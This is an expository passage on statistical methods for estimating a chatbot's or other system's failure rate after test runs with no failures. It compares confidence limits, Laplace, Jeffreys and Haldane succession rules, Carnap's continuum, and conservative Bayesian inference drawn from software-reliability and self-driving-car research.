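Suppose an evaluator runs 520 trials on each of 1,000 systems and calculates a 95% upper confidence limit for each system's failure rate. Of these systems, 990 fail once in 100 uses and 10 fail once in a million. About 33 of the 1,000 limits will be too low, fewer than the 50 that a 95% confidence level allows. About 15 systems will have no failures in their trials, and about five of those will be systems that fail once in 100 uses. The limit for a system with no failures is one in 174, so it will be wrong for about a third of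 these 15 systems. If all 1,000 systems failed once in a million uses, the same limit would always be right. The 95% guarantee covers all the tests together, whatever their results, so it would not apply if the evaluator published only the tests with no failures.

The upper limit depends on the confidence level the evaluator chooses. The same clean test gives a limit of one in 751 at 50% confidence, one in 174 at 95% and one in 113 at 99%. The probability that the next output is harmful can't depend on that choice, so the limit isn't that probability.

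Drug regulation sometimes uses the limit as an estimate anyway. Under regulatory guidance, companies should use the rule of three to assign a frequency category to a side effect that patients report only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is.

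### A guaranteed error rate or a probability for this system

Jerzy Neyman developed the general theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. His *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) describes the theory's purpose as "inductive behavior", meaning rules for adjusting actions to observations so that they succeed as often as possible. On this view, an evaluator can judge a release policy by how often it errs, without knowing how probable it is that a particular system is safe. For example, anyone can check that a policy of releasing systems only after 520 clean trials will let through about 0.5% of the systems that fail once in 100 uses, and an even smaller share of worse ones.

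It also requires no prior, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman method of confidence intervals* presents as its advantage over Bayesian inference. A developer who thinks a system is nearly perfect and a critic who expects it to fail constantly can agree on the limit without first resolving that disagreement.

The standard calculation behind the guarantee also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance, and that the trials are independent with a constant failure rate. Kaur points out that benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, which tend to succeed or fail together. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

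De Finetti called it untenable to fix an error rate of 1% or 5% regardless of the circumstances, as Neyman's approach does, and he complained that the procedures can't use all the available information. For example, an evaluator who knows that a nearly identical earlier version failed once in 10,000 uses still gets an upper limit of one in 174. Neyman replied that he offered procedures for people to use where they fit, not principles to impose on everyone. He also accepted that what counts as success and which errors are worse are subjective questions.

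Winkler and colleagues argue that a decision often requires a probability for the case at hand, and that a cautious bound can be a dangerous substitute. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one newborn in 250,000, so the probability that she had it depended heavily on how often the test gives a healthy baby a positive result.

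The straight rule puts this false-positive rate at zero, which would make it certain that she had the disorder. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000, and using that limit as the rate makes the probability of the disorder only about 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with expert opinion and estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which makes the probability 5.3%. A high estimate of the false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely, so it is not necessarily the cautious choice.

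A frequentist can object that the 5.3% is only as reliable as the expert opinion it is based on, and has no guaranteed error rate. This is a fair criticism, but the parents and doctors still had to decide what to do. An evaluator is in the same position when the consequences of a release depend on how many failures will occur, which an upper limit doesn't predict.

### Frequency rules and the frequency view of probability

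The straight rule is a method of prediction, while the frequency view is a theory of what "probability" means. Neyman jokingly credits the discovery of that theory's subject matter to the first crook who loaded a die, who must have noticed that each side comes up with a persistent frequency. This frequency is a measurable property of the die, like its size or weight. The theory does not cover questions that lack such a frequency. Neyman quotes another frequentist, Richard von Mises, who wrote that probability theory has nothing to do with whether Germany will go to war with Liberia again.

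Reichenbach accepted both the frequency view and the straight rule, but neither requires the other. Neyman, for example, accepted the frequency view without committing to the straight rule. For pass-or-fail trials, the straight rule's estimate, k/n, is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the failure rate that makes the observed results most probable. Neyman used maximum likelihood estimates only when their performance over repeated samples suited his purpose, and otherwise chose others. A frequentist can therefore reject a predicted failure rate of zero after a test with no failures, and can even use Laplace's rule if it performs well over many tests.

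Someone who regards all probabilities as degrees of belief can still use the straight rule, k/n, as an approximation when there is plenty of data. After 5,000 failures in a million trials, the straight rule gives a failure probability of 0.5%, and Laplace's rule gives 0.5001%. After only 520 trials without a failure, the straight rule gives zero and Laplace's rule gives one in 522, a difference of about 1,900 expected failures in a million uses.

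## Bayesian rules for the next trial and for many later uses

The straight rule and Laplace's rule give different predictions after a test with no failures, but both belong to one family of Bayesian rules. The rules in this family differ only in two numbers, which describe the evaluator's opinion before the test. The same two numbers determine the probability that a million later uses will all pass, and the rules' predictions differ far more for those million uses than for the next output.

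### Counting imaginary trials

Suppose an evaluator's prior over the failure rate θ has a density proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a and b are positive numbers. This is the Beta(a, b) distribution, and its mean is a/(a + b). To update it on a record, the evaluator multiplies it by the likelihood, θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which only means adding exponents:

θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a, and b + n − k in place of b. The predictive probability is its mean:

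P(next trial fails) = (k + a)/(n + a + b).

This is the straight rule applied to a record that begins with *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary passes. Fortini and Petrone describe an urn that behaves the same way. It starts with *a* balls marked "fail" and *b* marked "pass", and each ball drawn goes back in with another of the same kind. The urn's changing contents represent what the evaluator has learned.

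The sum a + b measures how firmly the evaluator holds the prior opinion. With a = 1 and b = 9,999, the evaluator starts with a predicted failure probability of one in 10,000, and 520 trials without a failure lower it only to one in 10,520. With a = 1 and b = 1, the starting prediction is one in two, and the same trials lower it to one in 522.

After n trials with no failures, the formula becomes a/(n + a + b), so the whole numerator comes from the prior. When a and b are small compared with n, halving a roughly halves the prediction, while changing b hardly affects it. Even after a large test, the prediction therefore remains roughly proportional to a, the number of imaginary failures the prior adds.

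Some exchangeable opinions don't fit the formula. The evaluator who considered only rates of one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 didn't have a Beta prior, and their predictions always stay between those rates. Fortini and Petrone cite a proof by Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker that, for pass-or-fail trials, Beta priors are the only ones whose predictions always change linearly with the observed frequency.

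### Laplace, Jeffreys and the straight rule

Laplace's rule sets a = b = 1, which makes the prior density flat. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, prove the rule without integrals, using a billiard table that Thomas Bayes imagined. Someone rolls a ball and notes where it stops. Each later ball counts as a failure if it stops to the left of the first, and as a pass if it stops to the right. The first ball's position represents the unknown failure rate.

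Suppose that 520 later balls all stop to the right of the first ball. The next ball could then take any of 522 places in the left-to-right order, all equally probable, because 521 balls are already on the table. It would be a failure only in the place at the far left, so the probability of failure is 1/522.

The Jeffreys rule, named after Harold Jeffreys, sets a = b = 1/2. OpenAI has used it in forecasts for its language models. It gives (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), which after the clean test is 0.5/521, or one in 1,042.

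As a and b both approach zero, the formula approaches k/n, the straight rule. The prior then concentrates near failure rates of 0 and 1, as if the evaluator expected the system either always to fail or never to fail. A single pass rules out the first possibility, which is why the straight rule reaches certainty so quickly. When a and b are exactly zero, the density no longer has a finite total, so it is not a valid prior.

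| Rule | Imaginary failures and passes | Before any trial | After one pass | After 520 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 in 522 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 in 1,042 |
| Straight rule | 0 and 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, John Maynard Keynes objected that Laplace's rule contradicts itself, because it treats the probability of an event as unknown, with every value equally likely, and yet sets that same probability at 1/2 before any observation. De Finetti's theorem removes the contradiction. The unknown quantity is a long-run frequency, while 1/2 is the evaluator's degree of belief about a single trial, averaged over the possible frequencies. But 1/2 is still a strange degree of belief that a chatbot trained to be harmless will fail on its next output.

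### Johnson's postulate and the number of output types

An evaluator can also arrive at the formula without starting from a prior. W. E. Johnson was uneasy with his own assumption that all proportions are equally likely, and he replaced it in an article published in 1932, after his death. His new postulate concerns predictions directly: the probability that the next outcome is of a given type depends only on how often that type has occurred and on the total number of trials. The statistician I. J. Good later called it the "sufficientness" postulate. Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, fills the gaps in Johnson's proof that, for exchangeable trials with at least three types, it leads to

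P(next outcome is of type i) = (nᵢ + aᵢ)/(n + A),

where nᵢ is the number of times type i has occurred, aᵢ is its imaginary count and A is the sum of the imaginary counts. The proof assumes that no record is impossible, that the trials aren't independent and that the sequence can continue without end.

An example with three types of output (harmful outputs, refusals and safe answers) shows the main step. Suppose two records of equal length differ in one output, which is a refusal in the first and a safe answer in the second. Both contain the same number of harmful outputs, so under the postulate the next output is equally likely to be harmful after either record. The three probabilities must add up to one, so replacing the safe answer with a refusal raises the predicted probability of a refusal by as much as it lowers that of a safe answer.

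This holds for any number of harmful outputs. An increase from 10 refusals to 11 can therefore be matched with the loss of one safe answer out of 50, or out of 300, and the predictions must change by the same amount each time. So every extra output of a type raises the prediction for that type by the same amount, which gives the straight-line formula.

The argument fails when the only outcomes are pass and fail. In a test of fixed length, the number of failures determines the number of passes, so there is no third count to vary. The postulate adds nothing to exchangeability, which already makes k and n the only relevant facts. An evaluator who scores outputs only as pass or fail therefore has to assume the straight line instead of deriving it from the postulate.

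Johnson warned that his postulate would not suit every problem. Suppose an evaluator sorts outputs into harmful, borderline and harmless. Someone who sees 200 borderline outputs in 520 will probably expect harm sooner than someone who sees none, but the postulate requires the same prediction from both. Good objected that it also leaves out how many types have appeared exactly once, exactly twice and so on, which can help predict types not yet seen.

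The predicted probability of harm also depends on how many types of output the evaluator defines. The extension of Laplace's rule to several types adds one imaginary occurrence of each type. After 520 harmless outputs, a test with one harmful type and one safe type gives a predicted probability of harm of 1/522. If the evaluator divides harm into nine categories and keeps one safe type, the same outputs give each harmful category a probability of 1/530, for a total of 9/530, or about one in 59.

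### Carnap's family of rules

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap unknowingly repeated much of Johnson's work in the 1940s and 1950s. He wanted a logic of induction that would fix how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Instead, he found a continuum of methods, one for each value of a number λ from zero upward:

P(next trial fails) = (k + λw)/(n + λ).

Here w is the share of the possible types that count as failures, so w = 1/2 if the only types are pass and fail, and λ is the total number of imaginary trials. Setting λ = 0 gives the straight rule. For two types, λ = 1 gives Jeffreys's rule and λ = 2 gives Laplace's. With λ = 100 and w = 1/2, the predicted chance of failure after 520 clean trials is still 50/620, or about one in 12.

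In the limit of infinite λ, the prediction stays at 1/2 whatever the test results. Treating every possible sequence of outcomes as equally probable gives the same prediction, because a clean record followed by a failure is then exactly as probable as the same record followed by a pass. This assumption prevents the evaluator from ever learning from the test, even though it sounds neutral.

Carnap rejected the straight rule because it gives certainty after any uniform sample, however small. He thought the choice among the other values of λ was practical, and he compared changing one's inductive method to changing "a saw or an automobile". The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach replied that a logic of induction can't have an adjustable part that people must set by some other means. This is a serious objection to Carnap's original aim, but not to using the formula to describe somebody's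 opinion.

Carnap's family is also too narrow for rare failures, because w depends on the list of types. To start from a prediction of one in 1,000, an evaluator would have to list 999 types of safe output for every harmful one. The Beta formula lets the evaluator choose the starting prediction and the number of imaginary trials separately.

### From the next output to the next million

The probability that m later uses all pass is a product of predictions, each made after one more pass than the last. Under Laplace's rule, with n clean trials so far, it is

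(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

P(no failure in m further trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For 520 clean trials and a million further uses, this is 521/1,000,521, or about 0.05%. Under Jeffreys's rule the product begins (n + ½)/(n + 1) × (n + 1½)/(n + 2) and doesn't cancel as neatly, but it is very close to the square root of n/(n + m), which is about 2.3% for the same trials and uses.

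Treating the prediction of 1/522 as a known, fixed failure rate would be a mistake, and the last column of the table shows the result.

| Further uses | No failure, Laplace's rule | No failure, Jeffreys's rule | No failure, rate fixed at 1 in 522 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.9% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| 520 | 50.0% | 70.7% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 22.2% | about 1 in 200 million |
| 100,000 | 0.52% | 7.2% | practically 0 |
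| 1,000,000 | 0.052% | 2.3% | practically 0 |

Laplace's rule and the fixed rate give the same probability that the next output fails and the same expected number of failures, but different probabilities of a run with no failures. Laplace's rule treats the failure rate as unknown, and each pass makes low rates more credible, so the predicted probability of failure keeps falling as long as no output fails.

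Counting doublings gives a quick check on these figures. After a clean record of any length, Laplace's rule gives about even odds that an equally long run will also be clean. Going from 520 trials to a million takes just under 11 doublings, and at even odds for each, the chance that 11 in a row are clean is one in 2,048, or 0.05%. Jeffreys's rule gives each doubling about a 71% chance of being clean, which makes the chance for all 11 about 2.2%.

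The two rules differ by a factor of two on the probability that the next output fails, but by a factor of 44 on the probability of a million outputs without a failure. The second gap is larger because the priors treat very low failure rates differently. Laplace's flat prior puts 0.01% of its probability on rates below one in 10,000, while Jeffreys's puts 0.64% there. A few hundred trials can't correct this difference, since systems with such low rates nearly always pass them all. Laplace's rule gives even odds of a million outputs without a failure only after about a million clean trials, and Jeffreys's rule after about 333,000.

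As m grows without limit, both probabilities fall to zero, because neither prior gives any probability to a rate of exactly zero. Zabell reports that philosophers took this as a serious setback for the Laplacean account of induction after C. D. Broad derived the formula for a finite population in 1918. If someone has examined 520 of a million ravens and found them all black, the formula gives a very low probability that all million are black. Augustus De Morgan, who popularized Laplace's work in England, had already accepted in 1838 that no finite experience could make it probable that the future will match the past forever.

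### The sunrise and Laplace's caveat

Laplace's sunrise calculation is the most famous and most ridiculed application of the rule. In 1814 he supposed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that it would rise tomorrow. The formula for many trials gives an even odder result for the next 4,000 years. The German philosopher Bobek put the chance of a sunrise on every day of that period at no more than two-thirds, and Zabell calculates it as 56%.

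Critics usually leave out Laplace's next sentence, where he added that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it. He meant the calculation for a person who knows only that the event has been repeated. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay, had made the same point with an imaginary observer newly arrived in the world, who watches the sun set and does not know whether it will return.

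Zabell adds that the rule doesn't apply to sunrises in any case, because they aren't exchangeable. Exchangeability would require that the sun be as likely to rise tomorrow and fail to rise the day after as to fail tomorrow and rise the day after. Most people think the first is very unlikely and the second much less likely still.

Knowledge beyond the trial counts can justify expecting either fewer or more failures than the rule predicts. De Morgan treated the rule's figures as minimums that further knowledge could only raise. This is reasonable for sunrises, because astronomy also supports the prediction that they will continue. But an evaluator who learns that every earlier model from the same developer was jailbroken within a week has reason to expect more failures than the rule predicts.

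### Littlewood and Strigini on failure-free software

The same arithmetic applies to safety-critical software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a long period without failures shows about a program in an aircraft or a nuclear plant. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

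They measured time in hours instead of trials and assumed a constant but unknown failure rate. With a flat prior over that rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. This is the continuous version of Laplace's formula, and it gives even odds of a second clean period as long as the first. An evaluator with no other evidence would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

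Littlewood and Strigini first considered the counterpart of the straight rule's prior, with both imaginary quantities close to zero. This prior works when there are many failures to count, but it gives no usable prediction after a run with no failures. They also noted that non-Bayesian methods generally give answers within a factor of ten of their Bayesian answers, unless the prior beliefs are very strong.

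One response is to forecast only a short way ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which operators release the cars in stages and calculate a lower bound on the probability of no failure over a limited future period. Under Laplace's rule, a stage a tenth as long as the clean record so far has about a 91% chance of passing without a failure. Dividing a million uses into such stages doesn't change the 0.05% chance that all million pass, but it lets the operator stop soon after the first failure.

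Developers who find a failure usually fix it, and may want to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. Under Laplace's rule, one failure in 520 trials raises the predicted chance that the next output fails from one in 522 to one in 261, and lowers the chance of another 520 clean trials from 50% to 25%. Another 522 clean trials would bring the prediction back to one in 522. Assuming that the fix changed nothing may still be too optimistic if it introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

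They also calculated what an evaluator would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be enough. In their example, the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has just completed a 1,000-hour test with no failures. One prior that meets this requirement after the test already gives the program a 45.8% chance before it. The other priors they tried started even closer to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior.

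A developer's earlier successes give only limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini applied the rule of succession to those successes too. If ten earlier systems built by the same method all met the requirement, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

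## How to choose a prior when no failure has been seen

Evaluators who accept exchangeability and have seen the same 520 clean trials can still assign almost any probability between zero and one to a million further clean outputs. This is because the trials hardly change their opinions about very low failure rates. They disagree most about how likely it is that the rate is exactly zero.

### Why a uniform prior rules out perfection

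The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so that probability stays zero no matter how many trials finish without a failure.

C. D. Broad's version for a finite population replaces this zero with a very small number. Suppose the test and the later uses make up N = 1,000,520 outputs, and every failure count from 0 to N is equally likely. The prior probability that all N outputs are clean is then 1/(N + 1), or about one in a million. The prior probability that the first n are clean is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability, after a clean test, that all N are clean:

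P(all N clean | first n clean) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

This is Laplace's formula for many trials again, and it gives the same 0.05% after the 520-trial test.

According to Zabell, Broad's result did much to prompt the early work of Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who argued that a general law needs a positive probability of its own before any observations. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) quotes Jeffreys's later description of their joint papers as "the basis of all my later work on scientific inference".

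### Haldane's rule

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that puts half its probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2024) derive the rule that follows from this prior in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*.

A perfect system produces a clean record with probability 1. Under the uniform half of the prior, n clean trials have probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/521 here. The test therefore multiplies the odds in favor of perfection by 521, and the probability of perfection rises from 1/2 to 521/522, or 99.8%. The next output can fail only if the system is imperfect, which has probability 1/522. In that case Laplace's rule applies and gives failure a probability of 1/522, so

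P(next trial fails) = 1/(n + 2)² = 1/522²,

or about 3.7 in a million. The probability of a million further clean outputs is

521/522 + 1/522 × 521/1,000,521 = 99.8%,

compared with 0.05% under the uniform prior alone.

The expected number of failures in those million uses falls from about 1,900 to 3.7. This figure averages a 99.8% chance of no failures with a small chance that the system fails about 1,900 times on average. If the 521st output is harmful, the system can't be perfect, and the predicted chance that the next output is harmful rises from one in 272,484 to one in 262.

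Haldane's rule extends to any prior probability w of perfection:

P(next trial fails) = (1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)).

Haldane's article has 1 instead of 1 − w in the numerator. Wagenmakers and colleagues consider this a typo, because the printed formula would give some chance of failure to a system that is certain never to fail.

The 99.8% depends heavily on the uniform half of the prior, which assumes that an imperfect chatbot produces harm in half its outputs on average. A test with no failures easily refutes that assumption, so probability shifts to the hypothesis that the chatbot is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior can look pessimistic before the test and still produce an optimistic prediction after it.

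Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors under which imperfect systems are more reliable. If an imperfect system's failure rate has a Beta(1, b) distribution, n trials without a failure multiply the odds that the system is perfect by 1 + n/b. With b = 9,999, the average failure rate is one in 10,000, and 520 trials without a failure multiply the odds by only 1.05. The table compares the two assumptions about imperfect systems.

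| Prior probability of perfection | Next output fails (uniform) | A million clean uses (uniform) | A million clean uses (average rate 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 522 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 794 | 34% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1 in 3,269 | 84% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 30,740 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 1 in 272,484 | 99.8% | 51.8% |

An evaluator might start with a 1% probability that a system never fails. With a uniform prior over the failure rate of an imperfect system, the probability of a million clean uses rises to 84% after the failure-free trials. If the evaluator instead assumes that an imperfect system typically fails once in 10,000 uses, that probability is only 2.1%. The second assumption is much closer to what evaluators know about released language models, so Haldane's 99.8% should not reassure anyone about a chatbot.

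### Whether a language model can be perfect

Haldane's prior suits a mathematical conjecture, which either has an exception or doesn't. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. For software, Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a high probability of perfection plausible when the program is extremely simple and its developers have checked it thoroughly, or when the claim covers only a specific kind of failure that a proof or rigorous check has excluded. They think large programs such as word processors have a negligible chance of being free of defects.

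A language model sampled at random fits neither situation well. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the standard formula never makes any of these probabilities exactly zero. Any harmful text short enough to fit in an output therefore has a nonzero chance of appearing. Many developers cut off the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some outputs impossible for a given prompt. But users can write too many different prompts for anyone to check that the cutoff always removes every harmful continuation.

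A failure rate above zero can still be too small to matter. A system that fails once in a trillion uses has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a million uses, so for this purpose the evaluator can treat it as perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for such systems and call the property "quasi-fault-freeness". The evaluator then has to defend a prior probability that the rate is far below one in a million.

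Ordinary code can sometimes justify putting half the prior on a failure rate of zero when the failure is narrow. If a simple program blocks every output that contains a particular string, a developer can check the program and reasonably put a high probability on that string never reaching a user. The same prior is hard to defend for "harmful output", because that category is much broader and depends on meaning and context, and a filter that is itself a language model has its own error rate.

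Even a well-supported probability that a system is perfect doesn't describe what happens if it is imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test would have revealed it. Testing is therefore useful even to someone who already strongly believes the system is perfect, because it can rule out the worst alternatives.

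### Priors from earlier systems

Evaluators can also base the prior on what they know about similar systems. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives formulas for programs that have passed every test. They combine random test results with prior assumptions about the probability of failure and information about which inputs the program will receive. Miller and colleagues considered the formulas particularly suitable for reusable and life-critical software. A follow-up study, *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, looks at how to obtain relevant information about a program and combine it with the test results.

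In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) note that information about a system and its development might sometimes supply numbers for a Beta prior. They assumed no such information for their own example, software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, and used a uniform prior. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Meeting it with the uniform prior takes 4,602 demands without a failure. The confidence-limit method takes 4,603, so the Bayesian calculation with this prior shortens the test by only one demand.

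An informative prior could make a larger difference. Suppose an evaluator tested the previous version of a chatbot 50,000 times and saw five failures. If the prior counts those trials in full, then after 520 clean trials of the new version, the predicted chance that the next output fails is 5/50,520, or one in 10,104. This is much lower than the one in 522 given by Laplace's rule, and it is based on real test results from the previous version.

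The new version differs from the old one, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the old record, and can't determine the right weight from that record. Counting it at a tenth of its weight gives a prior equivalent to half a failure in 5,000 trials. The predicted chance that the next output fails hardly changes, at one in 11,040. The chance of a million clean uses, however, rises from about one in 3.9 million to 7.4%, because the weaker prior gives more probability to the new version being much safer than the old one. It also gives more probability to the new version being much worse.

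This is the main objection to informative priors, and Littlewood and Strigini had the same doubt about counting a developer's earlier successes. Strigini and Povyakalo add that the reliability of those earlier products is uncertain, since a long run without failures doesn't prove that a program had no faults. Asking experts doesn't remove the difficulty. Weather forecasters and bookmakers can learn to judge probabilities well because they quickly find out whether they were right. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products, and for the most reliable ones almost never learns the true failure rate. A prior that doesn't represent the evidence can make the final assessment too pessimistic or "dangerously optimistic", in the words of *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

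### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator specifies only a few prior beliefs, such as the probability that the system meets its design goal. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the evaluator uses the one that gives the least favorable prediction after the test.

In the version Strigini and Povyakalo use, the evaluator states only a probability P that the system is perfect. The worst prior then puts all the remaining probability on a single rate r, which makes the chance of m more clean trials

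(P + (1 − P)(1 − r)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) ÷ (P + (1 − P)(1 − r)ⁿ).

A test with no failures practically rules out a high failure rate r, and if r is very low, the system will probably not fail later anyway. The worst value of r is somewhere in between and depends on how far ahead the evaluator wants to predict.

With P = 1/2 and 520 clean trials, the worst-case failure rate for the next 520 uses is about one in 590, and the chance that all of them are clean is 82.8%. For the next million uses, the worst-case rate is about one in 121,000, and the chance of a clean run is 50.1%, only a tenth of a percentage point above the evaluator's initial belief in perfection. Haldane's prior also gives perfection an initial probability of one half, but puts the chance of a clean million uses at 99.8%.

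Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Each mile is a trial, and a fatality is a failure. The developers have an engineering goal ε for the fatality rate, and the assessor states a probability c that the cars already meet it. The assessor wants to know how confident they can be, after n miles with k fatalities, that the rate is no higher than some less demanding bound p. The method minimizes

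P(θ ≤ p | record) = ∫₀ᵖ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ) ÷ ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

over every prior F for which P(θ ≤ ε) = c. The authors also set a floor under the rate, since a tire can fail even if the software is perfect.

For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability c exactly on ε and the rest just above p. The cars that meet the goal are then only just good enough, and the others miss the bound by so little that a clean record hardly counts against them. The odds that the rate is within the bound are at least

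c/(1 − c) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ.

In their main example, the bound is the 2013 fatality rate of American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal is 100 times lower. An earlier, widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, used confidence limits to find that self-driving cars would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers.

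| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| RAND study | 275 million |
| Conservative inference, 90% prior belief in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative inference, 10% prior belief in the goal | 476 million |

The difference comes from the starting odds. A 95% belief corresponds to odds of 19 to one. An assessor who starts with a 90% belief, or odds of nine to one, needs only enough miles to roughly double the odds. One who starts with a 10% belief, or odds of one to nine, needs enough miles to multiply them by 171. A conservative method can therefore require less testing than a confidence limit, which ignores the prior belief.

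Conservative inference loses its advantage over the RAND method once fatalities occur. After 43 fatalities, showing a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about five billion miles of driving by the RAND method and 79 billion by conservative inference with a 90% prior belief.

Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure before the test that the chatbot fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. After 520 clean trials, the guaranteed confidence is 93.8%, and reaching 95% would take about 755 clean trials. The same 520 trials raise the guaranteed confidence that the chatbot fails at most once in 10,000 uses only from 90% to 90.4%.

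The main objection is that the method is conservative only relative to the beliefs it starts with. The choice between a 90% and a 10% belief changes the required mileage sevenfold. If the 90% was wishful thinking, the method still treats it as a constraint, and the result depends on it. The method does limit what the assessor can claim beyond that belief. In the car example, no amount of driving without a failure can support a bound lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates.

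Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. A prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound may not give the highest expected failure rate, and reusing it for a different question makes the answer too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance of another 46 clean demands under a uniform prior. Under the worst prior that assigns the same probabilities to failure rates up to one in a million and up to one in 10,000, the same 99% chance requires 46,861 clean demands, so much of the apparent confidence came from the uniform prior's shape between those points.

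The method can also use an earlier version's record without assuming that the new version is the same. Suppose the old version of a car has completed 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to meet the human-driver bound in the example above. According to Zhao and colleagues, if the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it still needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct 90% belief that the car meets its engineering goal, only a weaker belief about how it compares with the old version.

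### Sets of priors and interval predictions

Under theories of imprecise probability, an evaluator who can't justify a single prior uses a set of them, updates each one on the record, and reports the lowest and highest predictions, rather than only the worst one as in conservative inference.

One simple set contains every Beta prior with a fixed total of s imaginary trials, however they divide between failures and passes. The lowest prediction comes from priors with almost no imaginary failures, and the highest from priors in which almost all the imaginary trials are failures:

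k/(n + s) ≤ P(next trial fails) ≤ (k + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, the interval before any trial runs from 0 to 1, which is a fair description of knowing nothing. After 520 trials without a failure, it runs from 0 to 2/522, or one in 261, and Laplace's prediction of one in 522 is the midpoint. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider it important that a theory of learning allow predictions to start out very imprecise and become more precise as observations come in.

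The set of priors also avoids a problem with the extended Laplace rule, whose prediction of harm depends on how many categories of harm the evaluator defines. With the set, the upper limit on the probability of any harm stays at s/(n + s) however many categories there are. The statistician Peter Walley called this property representation invariance and argued that no precise probability model can have it (de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur, 2007, *Immediate prediction under exchangeability and representation insensitivity*).

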